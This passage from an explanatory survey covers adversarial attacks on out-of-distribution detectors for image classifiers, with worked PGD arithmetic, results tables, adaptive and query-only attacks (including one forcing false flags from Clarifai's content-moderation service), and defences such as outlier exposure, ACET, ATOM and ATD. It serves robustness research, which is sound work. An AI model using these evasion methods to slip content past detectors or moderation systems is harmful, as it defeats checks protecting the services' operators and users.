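PGD needs the gradient of S. For the energy score, which is the logarithm of the softmax total, this gradient is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. In the earlier example, the probabilities are 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for bird. If brightening one pixel changes the three logits at rates of 3, −1 and 2, the energy score changes at a rate of 0.844 × 3 − 0.114 × 1 + 0.042 × 2 = 2.5. The logarithm of the confidence is the cat logit minus the energy score, so it changes at a rate of 3 − 2.5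 = 0.5. PGD uses only the sign of the rate, so it brightens this pixel whether it is raising the energy score or the confidence. The two attacks differ for a pixel that raises all three logits equally, because brightening it raises the energy score but leaves the confidence unchanged.

Suppose an attack on an energy detector starts from the house number described earlier, which scored 7.11 against a threshold of 9. The score changes at an average rate of 0.05 per pixel value, and each step moves all 3,072 values by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score. One step then adds 3,072 × 0.05 / 255 = 0.60. The score is 8.92 after three steps and 9.52 after four, so the detector accepts an image in which no value has moved by more than 4/255. With a budget of 8/255, four more steps would raise the score to 11.93, above the real CIFAR-10 photograph's 11.19. Attacks can push AUROC below 50% in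 this way. In a real network, the gains vary more from step to step because the gradient changes with the image.

### How the damage grows with the budget

Stoica and colleagues ran both attacks on five undefended post-hoc detectors, using ResNet-18 networks. One detector, fDBD, estimates how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes, on the assumption that OOD inputs are closer to them. The table shows AUROC under attack with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over six sets of OOD images.

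| Detector | OOD raised, 2/255 | OOD raised, 4/255 | OOD raised, 8/255 | Familiar lowered, 2/255 | Familiar lowered, 4/255 | Familiar lowered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 72.0% | 52.4% | 26.0% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
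| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The paper does not report AUROC without an attack for these five, but a lightly smoothed version of GEN reached 91.15% on unaltered images, which gives a rough baseline.

At 2/255, every detector still does somewhat better than guessing after an attack raises the OOD scores. This margin is of little practical use, because FPR95 for softmax confidence is already 92.59%, and it rises to 99.99% at 8/255.

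On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of OOD images reduces AUROC more than lowering the scores of familiar images, for every detector and budget. On CIFAR-100, the more damaging attack depends on the detector. At 8/255, the energy detector's AUROC is 5.2% when the attack raises OOD scores and 2.1% when it lowers familiar ones, and lowering familiar scores is also more damaging for GEN and ODIN. For softmax confidence, raising OOD scores is still more damaging (5.7% against 18.5%), and for fDBD the two attacks are equally damaging. An evaluation that tries only one direction can therefore miss the worse attack. AUROC also doesn't distinguish between missed OOD images and false alarms.

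Searching around each input can make a detector more robust to one kind of attack and less robust to another. PRO, for example, alters each input to lower its score, because the scores of OOD inputs tend to fall further than those of familiar inputs. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, adding PRO to fDBD raised AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% when the attack lowered the scores of familiar inputs, but reduced it from 30.4% to 28.4% when the attack raised the scores of OOD inputs.

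### Getting a chosen label past the detector

Some attackers need the classifier to assign a particular label, as well as the detector to accept the image. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs meant to make a traffic-sign classifier mistake them for real ones, and got the label they wanted in 95.2% of attempts. A detector that relies on softmax confidence adds little difficulty to such an attack, because this confidence is the highest probability given to any label, so an image with a 99% probability for the chosen label also has 99% confidence.

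Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network by altering OOD images with 100 steps of PGD towards a random label. They set the threshold so that ODIN accepted 95% of in-distribution images, and it then caught more than 78% of unaltered OOD images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ODIN missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of altered photographs and handwritten digits, and with 16/255 it missed at least 97.4%. It missed only 4.2% of altered random noise, even at 16/255. But nearly all of the altered noise evaded detection on a network with a different architecture, so noise is not inherently a harder starting point for the attack.

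The two aims can conflict when the detector measures something other than confidence. An image may have a high probability of being a ship while its features remain far from those of any real ship. The attacker can then combine the aims in one objective, for example:

maximize log(probability of the chosen label) + c × min(S(x + δ) − threshold, 0)

The second term is a penalty for scoring below the threshold. For the house number with a score of 7.11 and a threshold of 9, it is −1.89c. The penalty is zero once the score reaches 9, and the rest of the search can go toward the label. An attacker may have to try several values of c, because the detector still flags the image if c is too small, and the search makes too little progress on the label if c is too large.

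Carlini and Wagner used a similar penalty against a detector that estimates how densely the training examples surround an input's features. Their penalty was zero once an image's density was above the median for training images. They first searched for an image with the chosen label, then searched from there for one that also passed the detector. On handwritten digits, passing the detector required increasing the total change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against attacks that ignored it, because the adversarial example had a higher density than the original photograph 80% of the time.

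Against a detector that was itself a neural network, they merged the detector and the classifier into one classifier with an extra class, "detected". The logit of this class was

(D + 1) × largest ordinary logit

where D is positive if the detector flags the image. If the largest ordinary logit is 4, a D of 0.5 gives "detected" a logit of 6, so it wins. A D of −0.5 gives it a logit of 2, and the image keeps its ordinary label. Any attack that gets a chosen label from the merged classifier therefore also evades the detector. On handwritten digits it always succeeded, with a total change only about 10% larger than without the detector.

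### Detectors that use feature distances

Against the Mahalanobis score, the attacker has to move an input's features towards a class average instead of raising a logit. If the features vary independently, the distance is the sum of

(difference from the class average)² / variance

over all features. Suppose an input differs from the average by 3 in a feature with variance 9 and by 1 in a feature with variance 0.1. The distance is 9/9 + 1/0.1 = 11. Halving the first difference lowers it only to 10.25, but halving the second lowers it to 3.5. The attacker gains most from features that hardly vary in the training data, because small changes in them count for so much.

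Fort attacked a large vision transformer that was pretrained on a broad collection of photographs and then trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as the near-OOD test set. Without an attack, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 97.98%, slightly better than the roughly 96% estimated for people. Fort then took 30 gradient steps to raise the scores of 128 OOD images. The table gives AUROC before the attack and after it with a budget of only 1/255.

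| Detector | Before attack | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | under 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the average of all the training features, regardless of class. A change that moves the features towards the training data as a whole lowers both distances, so its effect partly cancels out. This may be why the relative score was more robust to the attack. Its advantage was smaller when the OOD images were house numbers. The attack then reduced AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22% for the relative score, and from 99.40% to 34.47% for the ordinary one. House numbers are easier than CIFAR-10 photographs to distinguish from CIFAR-100, but the attack was at least as effective on them.

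The CLIP detector compares an image with two lists of class names, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Its score is the best match on the familiar list minus the best match on the unfamiliar list. An attacker can raise the score by making an airplane picture look more like any familiar class and less like "airplane". CLIP was the least robust of the four detectors, although it had performed about as well as softmax confidence before the attack.

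These losses depend heavily on image size. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 × 32 before altering them. This gave the attack 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. When Fort altered the small images before enlarging them, the Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 93.11% at 1/255. The comparison used only 32 images, but the difference is large. It therefore matters whether a real attacker can submit large files or only small ones.

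Averaging the scores of two networks also helped, even though the attack targeted the average. Under attack at a resolution of 224 × 224, the relative Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 69.82% and 68.53% on the separate networks and 78.64% on the pair, still far below the pair's 97.69% without an attack.

Nearest-neighbour detectors present a different obstacle, because their gradients are unreliable. The score depends only on the closest stored example, and a small change to the image can make a different example the closest, abruptly changing the direction the attack should follow. The detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) flags damaged products by comparing small patches of a photograph with patches from a few photographs of intact ones, using features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. To attack it, Khan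 and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict each patch's distance to its nearest stored example. Unlike the true distance, this prediction has a smooth enough gradient for PGD to follow. After 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, the detector rated damaged products as more normal than intact ones.

### Why the attack has to include the detector

All these attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker knows how the defence works and targets its final decision. A weaker kind of test checks whether the detector flags adversarial examples made to fool only the classifier, which can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose an attack on the classifier changes the logits for cat, dog and bird from 4, 2 and 1 to 4, 4.1 and 1. The label is now "dog", so the attack succeeds and stops. But the confidence is only 51%, so a confidence detector flags the image. An attacker who knew about the detector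 would continue until the logits were, say, 1, 7 and 1, which raises the confidence to 99.5%.

Carlini and Wagner found this pattern repeatedly. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made by two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Once they included the detector in the attack's objective, they could evade it with changes too small to see. Another method's apparent statistical signature of adversarial digits came from the image borders, which are almost always black in ordinary digit images. An attacker can evade this method by leaving the borders unchanged.

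A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence works. One of the ten defences switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the network's predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged classifier like the one described above, but the defence still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their objective, whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. They then searched for images that got the chosen label from many fixed random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as without the defence, though people still could not see them. They considered it the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

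Sehwag and colleagues met a similar obstacle and did not overcome it. Their second OOD detector used a classifier trained to be uncertain about synthetic images near the edge of the training data. The detector missed at most 47.5% of altered images, and the miss rate stayed well below 100% even without a limit on pixel changes. An attacker with no limit could in principle turn the image into an ordinary photograph, which the detector would accept, so the search must have failed to find changes that would work. They suspected that the gradients guiding the search were uninformative.

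In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors against attacks that targeted only the classifier. They rated only two, the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores, as even partly robust. They want every new detector to face this test as a first level, with adaptive attacks as the last, but they do not think resisting adaptive attacks should be the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs that occur by chance. If someone has a reason to attack the system, however, only adaptive attacks can show whether the detector is robust enough, and a detector that fails the first level has no chance of passing the last.

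Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, criticized earlier evaluations of trained defences. Some had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some had left the in-distribution images unaltered, and some had used perturbation budgets as small as 1/255, although people hardly notice a change of 8/255. When the team attacked the detectors directly at 8/255, nearly all the defences did worse than guessing.

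Attackers can also alter an image in ways that limits on pixel changes don't cover. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched over several kinds of change and found that all ten strong detectors it tested performed notably worse under more than one of them. The three detectors specially trained against small pixel changes were vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or stretching the image. Good performance against pixel changes of up to 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand affine changes.

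### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only send images to a system and read the scores it returns can estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how much the score changes. Doing this for each of 3,072 values would take thousands of queries per step, so Sehwag and colleagues changed random groups of pixels together. They attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable categories. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise, all labelled "safe" by the service. They got every image classified into each of the four objectionable categories, with an average confidence of 0.7 and about 3,000 queries per attack. Someone who uploaded many such images could keep human moderators busy with false alarms.

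This method needs a numerical score, so it wouldn't work on a system that returns only "accepted" or "flagged". An attacker can instead train a substitute, attack it with gradients and hope the resulting images also fool the real system. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two copies of a detector on different halves of the digit data. Images that evaded one copy also evaded the other 84% of the time, and 98% when the changes to the images were about 28% larger. In this test the attacker still had full access to the classifier and lacked only the detector. For the density detector, a separate 5% of the training data was enough to build a substitute that worked equally well. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives little protection if an attacker knows its design and can obtain similar data.

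### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

If computing time is unlimited, detecting that someone has altered a photograph is not much easier than labelling the altered photograph correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that resists attacks of a given size can then be turned into a classifier that resists attacks half that size.

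The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it labels the photograph correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that always gives a label:

1. Show the image to the original system. If the system accepts it, use its label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

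Suppose someone has altered the photograph by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 covers only images within ε/2 of the altered photograph, so they are all within ε of the unaltered one. Within that distance, the original system correctly labels every image it accepts. The search always finds an accepted image, because the unaltered photograph is within range and the system accepts it. The new classifier is therefore correct for every change up to ε/2. For example, a detector that is robust at 8/255 implies a classifier that is robust at 4/255.

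The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that if a classifier is robust at ε/2, a system that uses it and rejects any image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2 is robust at ε.

Step 2 requires searching every image around an input, which nobody can do efficiently, so the resulting classifier may be far too slow to run. However, it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argued that robust classifiers seemed to be limited more by data than by computing time. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known, the most likely explanation is that the tests were too weak.

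Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One, by Raghuram and colleagues, reported at most 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors on CIFAR-10, for a total change of up to 4. Even if these errors never overlap, the system handles at least 56% of images correctly. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of up to 2, when the best known classifier had 10%. The detector's results on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which no detector could withstand. Among defences with proofs, the results for classifiers and detectors were close. The best classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

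The theorem covers altered versions of familiar images, each of which has a correct label. It applies, for example, to a system designed to handle altered mammograms by sending them to a radiologist. It doesn't directly apply to OOD inputs, because an altered house number has no correct label for an animal classifier. Tramèr's definition of robustness places no condition on such an image, so a system could satisfy the definition and still accept every altered house number. Conversely, a detector could reliably flag altered noise while the classifier behind it confuses slightly altered cats with dogs. Treating "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as two labels would make the detector an ordinary classifier with no option to reject, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that classifier's task is.

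Experiments also suggest that robustness around familiar images doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack produced the intended label for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, but for 87.9% of images that started as random noise.

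## Training with noise and outliers, and how it held up

A standard classifier is trained only on images from its classes, so its training doesn't penalize high confidence on other images. Several defences add such images to the training data and try to teach the network to give them low confidence.

### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the simplest version, which gives fooling images their own class. They evolved CPPN images to fool a trained network, added them to the training data under the new label, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They could then evolve images to fool the second network, add these to the same class, and train a third.

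Training on fooling images failed on handwritten digits. The second network trained on 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and each later network trained on 1,000 more than the one before. The median confidence for newly evolved images was 97.42% on the second network. It fell to 72.52% on the fourth and 76.13% on the seventh, but rose again each time and was 99.15% on the fifteenth. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

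The result was different on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, because fewer had not helped. One round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

The researchers suspected that a network can learn to tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognizable CPPN images that visitors had bred on Picbreeder. It classified 45 of them as fooling images, although it had not been trained on any like them. The network had therefore learned to recognize the general style of CPPN images, which helps explain why new ones seldom fooled it.

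That explanation also limits the result, because recognizing one style may not help against another. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the retrained network only with CPPN images, not with static or gradient ascent. They also stopped each search after 5,000 generations. Gupta and colleagues later ran longer searches on AlexNet and showed that a low median can result from stopping a search too early.

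### Outlier exposure

Instead of adding a class, engineers can train the existing classes to have equal probabilities on images that belong to none of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large collection of unrelated photographs, called outliers. The network minimizes the sum of two terms:

for a training image: −log(probability of the correct class)

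for an outlier: λ × (average of −log(probability) over all classes)

The constant λ, which was 0.5 for images, sets how much weight the outliers get in training. If a classifier gives an outlier the probabilities 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% for cat, dog and bird, the three values of −log(probability) are 0.17, 2.17 and 3.17, and their average is 1.84. If each class gets a probability of one third, the average is 1.10, the lowest possible. Training reduces this average, which pushes the probabilities for outliers towards equality.

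For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets and tested on different kinds of images. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. With the CIFAR-10 detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of ordinary images it wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

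Outliers helped even when they did not resemble the test images. A house-number classifier trained with natural scenes as outliers became better at flagging emojis. But the outliers had to be varied, and using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Adding noise to the training photographs also hardly helped, because the network quickly learned to spot that particular noise. Training the network to put outliers in a separate reject class worked less well than training it to give them equal probabilities across the existing classes.

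These tests used unoptimized images. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) later attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure. Its AUROC fell from 98.82% to 0.34%, lower than the 13.82% of a standard network under the same kind of attack. Outlier exposure had lowered confidence on the outliers themselves, but not on slightly altered copies of unfamiliar images.

### Noise, and the worst image near it

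Hein and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, using noise instead of photographs as the outliers. They wanted a defence that did not depend on guessing which unfamiliar images would turn up. Half the noise images were random pixels, and the other half were training images with their pixels shuffled. They blurred all the images slightly, so that neighbouring pixels were alike, and then restored the contrast.

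Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds this term to the usual loss for each noise image z:

λ × log(confidence on z)

With ten classes, the logarithm is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 100% and −2.30 when it gives every class 10%. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

CEDA lowers the confidence only at the noise images it happens to draw. A second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), uses the most confident image nearby:

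λ × (largest value of log(confidence on u) for any image u within ε of z)

Suppose a network has 12% confidence in a noise image but 97% in a slightly altered copy. CEDA's term is log 0.12, or −2.12, which is already close to its minimum, so training hardly changes the network. ACET's term is log 0.97, or −0.03, so training pushes down the confidence in the copy. To find such copies, Hein and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on each noise image. The perturbation limit was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, but the altered images still looked like noise.

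For the test, they ran 200 steps on new noise images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 networks, with mean confidence first and AUROC in brackets.

| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% (82.7%) | 10.0% (100%) | 10.0% (100%) |
| Adversarial noise | 100% (3.5%) | 98.5% (3.2%) | 11.2% (99.9%) |
| House numbers | 80.0% (85.0%) | 32.7% (97.8%) | 26.3% (98.1%) |
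| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% (85.6%) | 76.1% (85.0%) | 76.4% (85.2%) |

CEDA worked perfectly on noise but didn't help against adversarial noise, so training has to include the attack. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.87% with both standard training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

But on photographs from CIFAR-100, neither method made any real difference. These have the same kind of structure as CIFAR-10 photographs, and training on noise does not help a network tell the two apart. Hein and colleagues did not attack the unfamiliar photographs, so their good result under attack applies only to images that start as noise.

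### Attacking the outliers during training

Later methods combined ACET's search with the photographs used in outlier exposure. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted a detector that would also keep accepting familiar images after an attack. Their method, ALOE, therefore trains the network on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers. It changes each familiar image to make the correct label less likely, and each outlier to make the probabilities less equal.

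They compared ALOE with versions that leave out some of its parts. The table gives AUROC averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. In the last two columns, the attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 10.34% | 2.39% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54% | 25.13% | 2.94% |
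| Attacked familiar images, no outliers | 87.23% | 66.73% | 41.34% |
| Attacked familiar images, unaltered outliers | 97.76% | 78.39% | 53.80% |
| ALOE | 98.34% | 91.26% | 61.20% |

Each part helped, but the test was mild. The budget was 1/255, and the attack took ten steps from one random starting point, with each step as large as the whole budget. Even so, ALOE's FPR95 was 53.99% on CIFAR-10 and 92.01% on CIFAR-100, so the detector accepted most of the altered images at the usual threshold. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked ALOE, among other trained defences, at 8/255, as a baseline for their own detector, ATD. More recent work with the same aim includes *HALO* (2025), which trains a network to resist attacks on both its labels and its detector.

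ATOM again uses an extra class. Its detector score is the negative of this class's probability, so a higher score still means a more familiar input. During training, ATOM uses PGD to alter half of the outliers so that they score as familiar, and trains the network to put all the outliers, altered or not, in the extra class.

It also chooses its outliers. Most pictures from the web look nothing like CIFAR photographs, and a network soon learns to reject them, after which they teach it little. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM therefore does the following:

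1. Draw 400,000 random outliers.
2. Compute the probability that the current network gives the extra class for each one.
3. Sort the outliers from the lowest probability to the highest.
4. Skip the first 50,000 and train on the next 100,000.

The network scores the outliers at the top of the list as most similar to its training images. ATOM skips some of them because a large web collection contains near-copies of CIFAR photographs, which the network should not learn to reject. For CIFAR-100, it skips the first 200,000.

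Chen and colleagues supported this choice with a proof for a simple model, in which the familiar data form a round cloud and the detector is a sphere drawn around it. A distant outlier stays outside the sphere even if the sphere is badly centred, so only outliers near the cloud help to place the centre. They showed that choosing such outliers can reduce the number of familiar examples needed, in one case with 10,000 dimensions from on the order of 1,000 to on the order of 100. The proof does not cover neural networks.

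On CIFAR-10, ATOM had an AUROC under attack of 88.94%, compared with 78.05% for a version of ACET that used photographs instead of noise as outliers. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.03% and 59.45%. ATOM's figure on CIFAR-10 fell to 68.64% without the choice of outliers, and to 1.22% without the attack during training. Even without that attack, the extra class detected unaltered, unfamiliar photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.28%.

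### The retest

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) retested ATOM and ACET with stronger attacks. Bitterwolf and Hein had helped develop ACET.

Meinke and colleagues first tested the networks that Chen and colleagues had released, which had been trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and a budget of 8/255. Because the creators of that collection had since withdrawn it over offensive labels, Meinke and colleagues also trained new networks with the original code. For these they chose OpenImages as the source of outliers, ResNet-18 as the network and a budget of 0.01. They attacked both sets of networks with a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255, and altered only the unfamiliar images.

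The table gives AUROC under attack. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 photographs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 photographs for networks trained on CIFAR-100. For comparison, standard networks were 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.4% accurate on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOM, retrained | 93.6% | 21.7% | 24.1% | 20.1% | 73.2% |
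| CIFAR-10, ACET, retrained | 93.4% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ATOM, released | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET, released | 91.5% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM, retrained | 68.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ACET, retrained | 73.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM, released | 75.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
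| CIFAR-100, ACET, released | 74.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the networks did far worse than guessing on all three image datasets. The released ATOM networks are the clearest case, because Chen and colleagues chose how those networks were trained, and the networks failed against changes much smaller than those they had trained on.

Two networks did better. One, the retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100, stayed at or above 50% on all four sets, but it was about nine points less accurate than a standard network. At the usual threshold, it still accepted at least 94.7% of the altered images from each of the three image datasets, so a system that sends flagged images to a person would have let nearly all of them through without review.

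The other exception is the released ACET network for CIFAR-10, which kept an AUROC of 80.5% to 95.0% on the image datasets and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. This contradicts Meinke and colleagues' statement that the released networks did even worse than the retrained ones. It also puts ACET ahead of ATOM on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the original ranking. The retrained and released networks differ in their outliers, training budget and architecture, so the table does not show why this one stayed robust. Meinke and colleagues also found that training with either method could produce inconsistent results, sometimes with almost no robustness.

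The choice of test images explains part of the gap between the old and new figures. Chen and colleagues averaged over six sets. On two of them, iSUN and a resized version of LSUN, the retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-10 still had an AUROC above 98%. Its average over all six is 55.0%, which is much better than the 20% to 24% in the table but far below the published 88.94%, even with the smaller budget.

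The retest did not include the original ACET networks, which were trained on noise with a budget of 0.3. Their AUROC of 99.9% on adversarial noise is therefore still based on the 200-step attack from 2018.

### Why the first attacks stalled

A gradient attack uses the gradient of the network's score to decide how to change an image. ACET and ATOM train a network to give the same low score to every image near an outlier, and if all the scores in a region are equal, the gradient there is zero. This problem, called vanishing gradients, can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attack stops making progress even if there are images that would fool the network.

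Suppose an attacker changes an image in some direction, and the confidence stays at exactly 10% until the change reaches 60% of the budget, then climbs to 95%. PGD starting from the unaltered image computes a gradient of zero and never moves, however many steps it takes. The final confidence is 10%, so the evaluation counts the image as safely rejected. Even a faint slope would have been enough to move PGD, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

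The gradient can be exactly zero in an ordinary network. If all the ReLU units in a layer are off, a small change to the pixels doesn't change the output. Rounding can also make the gradient zero. If the extra class's logit is 20 higher than all the others combined, its probability is about two billionths below 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so it rounds the probability to 1, and a gradient computed from this number is zero.

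Training against PGD can make the problem worse. The loss depends only on the altered images that PGD finds. Training can lower it by removing a nearby region of high confidence, or by flattening the area where PGD starts so that PGD no longer finds that region. In the second case, a test with a similar attack would also miss the region. This risk is greater for these detectors than for ordinary adversarial training, which does not aim for equal scores.

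### How the retest searched

Meinke and colleagues ran several attacks on each image, all aimed directly at the detector score, and kept the worst result. One was a 200-step version of PGD that started from seven different points within the budget:

- a version of the image with lower contrast, made by moving every pixel up to 0.01 closer to mid-grey, so that 0.80 becomes 0.79 and 0.30 becomes 0.31;
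- three random points within the budget;
- three copies of the image with very faint random noise.

If the surface is flat at one of these points, it may slope at another. In the example above, an attack that started beyond the 60% mark would be on the slope.

This attack also adjusted its step size, starting at 0.1, ten times the budget, so that it could cross a flat area in one step. It halved the step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence, and otherwise increased it by 10%. Four failures in a row from the start would reduce it to 0.00625, small enough to search within the budget. The attack also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and can keep the search moving where the gradient is weak. On the CIFAR networks, Meinke and colleagues added a second gradient attack that adapts its step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts.

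The last attack, Square Attack, used no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that raise the score, much like the evolutionary searches that produced the first fooling images. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it could jump across a flat region that would have stopped PGD.

There is some evidence that this combination of attacks was strong. The paper also introduces ProoD, a detector with a proven lower limit on its AUROC. On the main test sets, the attacks lowered ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 points of that limit, so no attack could have done much better against it there. ATOM and ACET have no such limit, and Meinke and colleagues thought a more sophisticated attack might well lower those detectors' scores further.

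The remaining high scores are therefore hard to interpret. For CIFAR-10, the retrained ATOM network's AUROC under attack was 98.4% on resized LSUN images but 12.1% on cropped ones. It was only 22.3% on new images from OpenImages, the source of the network's training outliers. It was 100% on uniform random noise, but Meinke and colleagues could not tell whether a stronger attack would lower that score too.

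## Novelty detectors trained against attack since 2022

The retest of ATOM and ACET showed that training on altered outliers often fails against a strong attack. Newer detectors usually face a harder test than the one ATOM and ACET first passed. The attacker lowers the scores of familiar images as well as raising those of OOD images, often with perturbations of 8/255.

Attacking both familiar and OOD images lowers AUROC much more than attacking only one kind. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.8, an OOD image scores 0.5, and the attack can move any score by 0.2. Lowering the first score to 0.6 or raising the second to 0.7 leaves the images in the right order, but doing both reverses them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported both one-sided and two-sided attacks but considered one-sided attacks more realistic. Someone who wants to get an OOD image past a detector usually has no reason to alter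 familiar images.

### A generator of unfamiliar features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that most earlier defences failed at 8/255, and built a detector of their own called ATD (adversarially trained discriminator). It has three parts. The first is an adversarially trained classifier without its last layer, which turns an image into features. The second, a generator, turns random numbers into artificial features. The third, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a set of features came from a familiar image, and this probability is the detector score. Training repeats four steps:

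1. Alter familiar images with PGD to lower their scores, and train the discriminator to score them high anyway.
2. Alter outliers to raise their scores, and train the discriminator to score them low. The outliers were photographs of food.
3. Train the discriminator to score the generated features low, without altering them.
4. Train the generator to make features that score high.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues had the generator make features rather than images, because images have far more dimensions and are harder to imitate. The generator searches for features that fool the discriminator, much as an attacker would. Attacking the generated features as well made the results worse, probably because they keep changing during training.

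The table gives AUROC under PGD attack at 8/255 for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of OOD images. The attack used 100 steps against ATD and ATOM and 10 against the others.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar lowered | OOD raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis score | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
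| Adversarially trained classifier, OpenMax score | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

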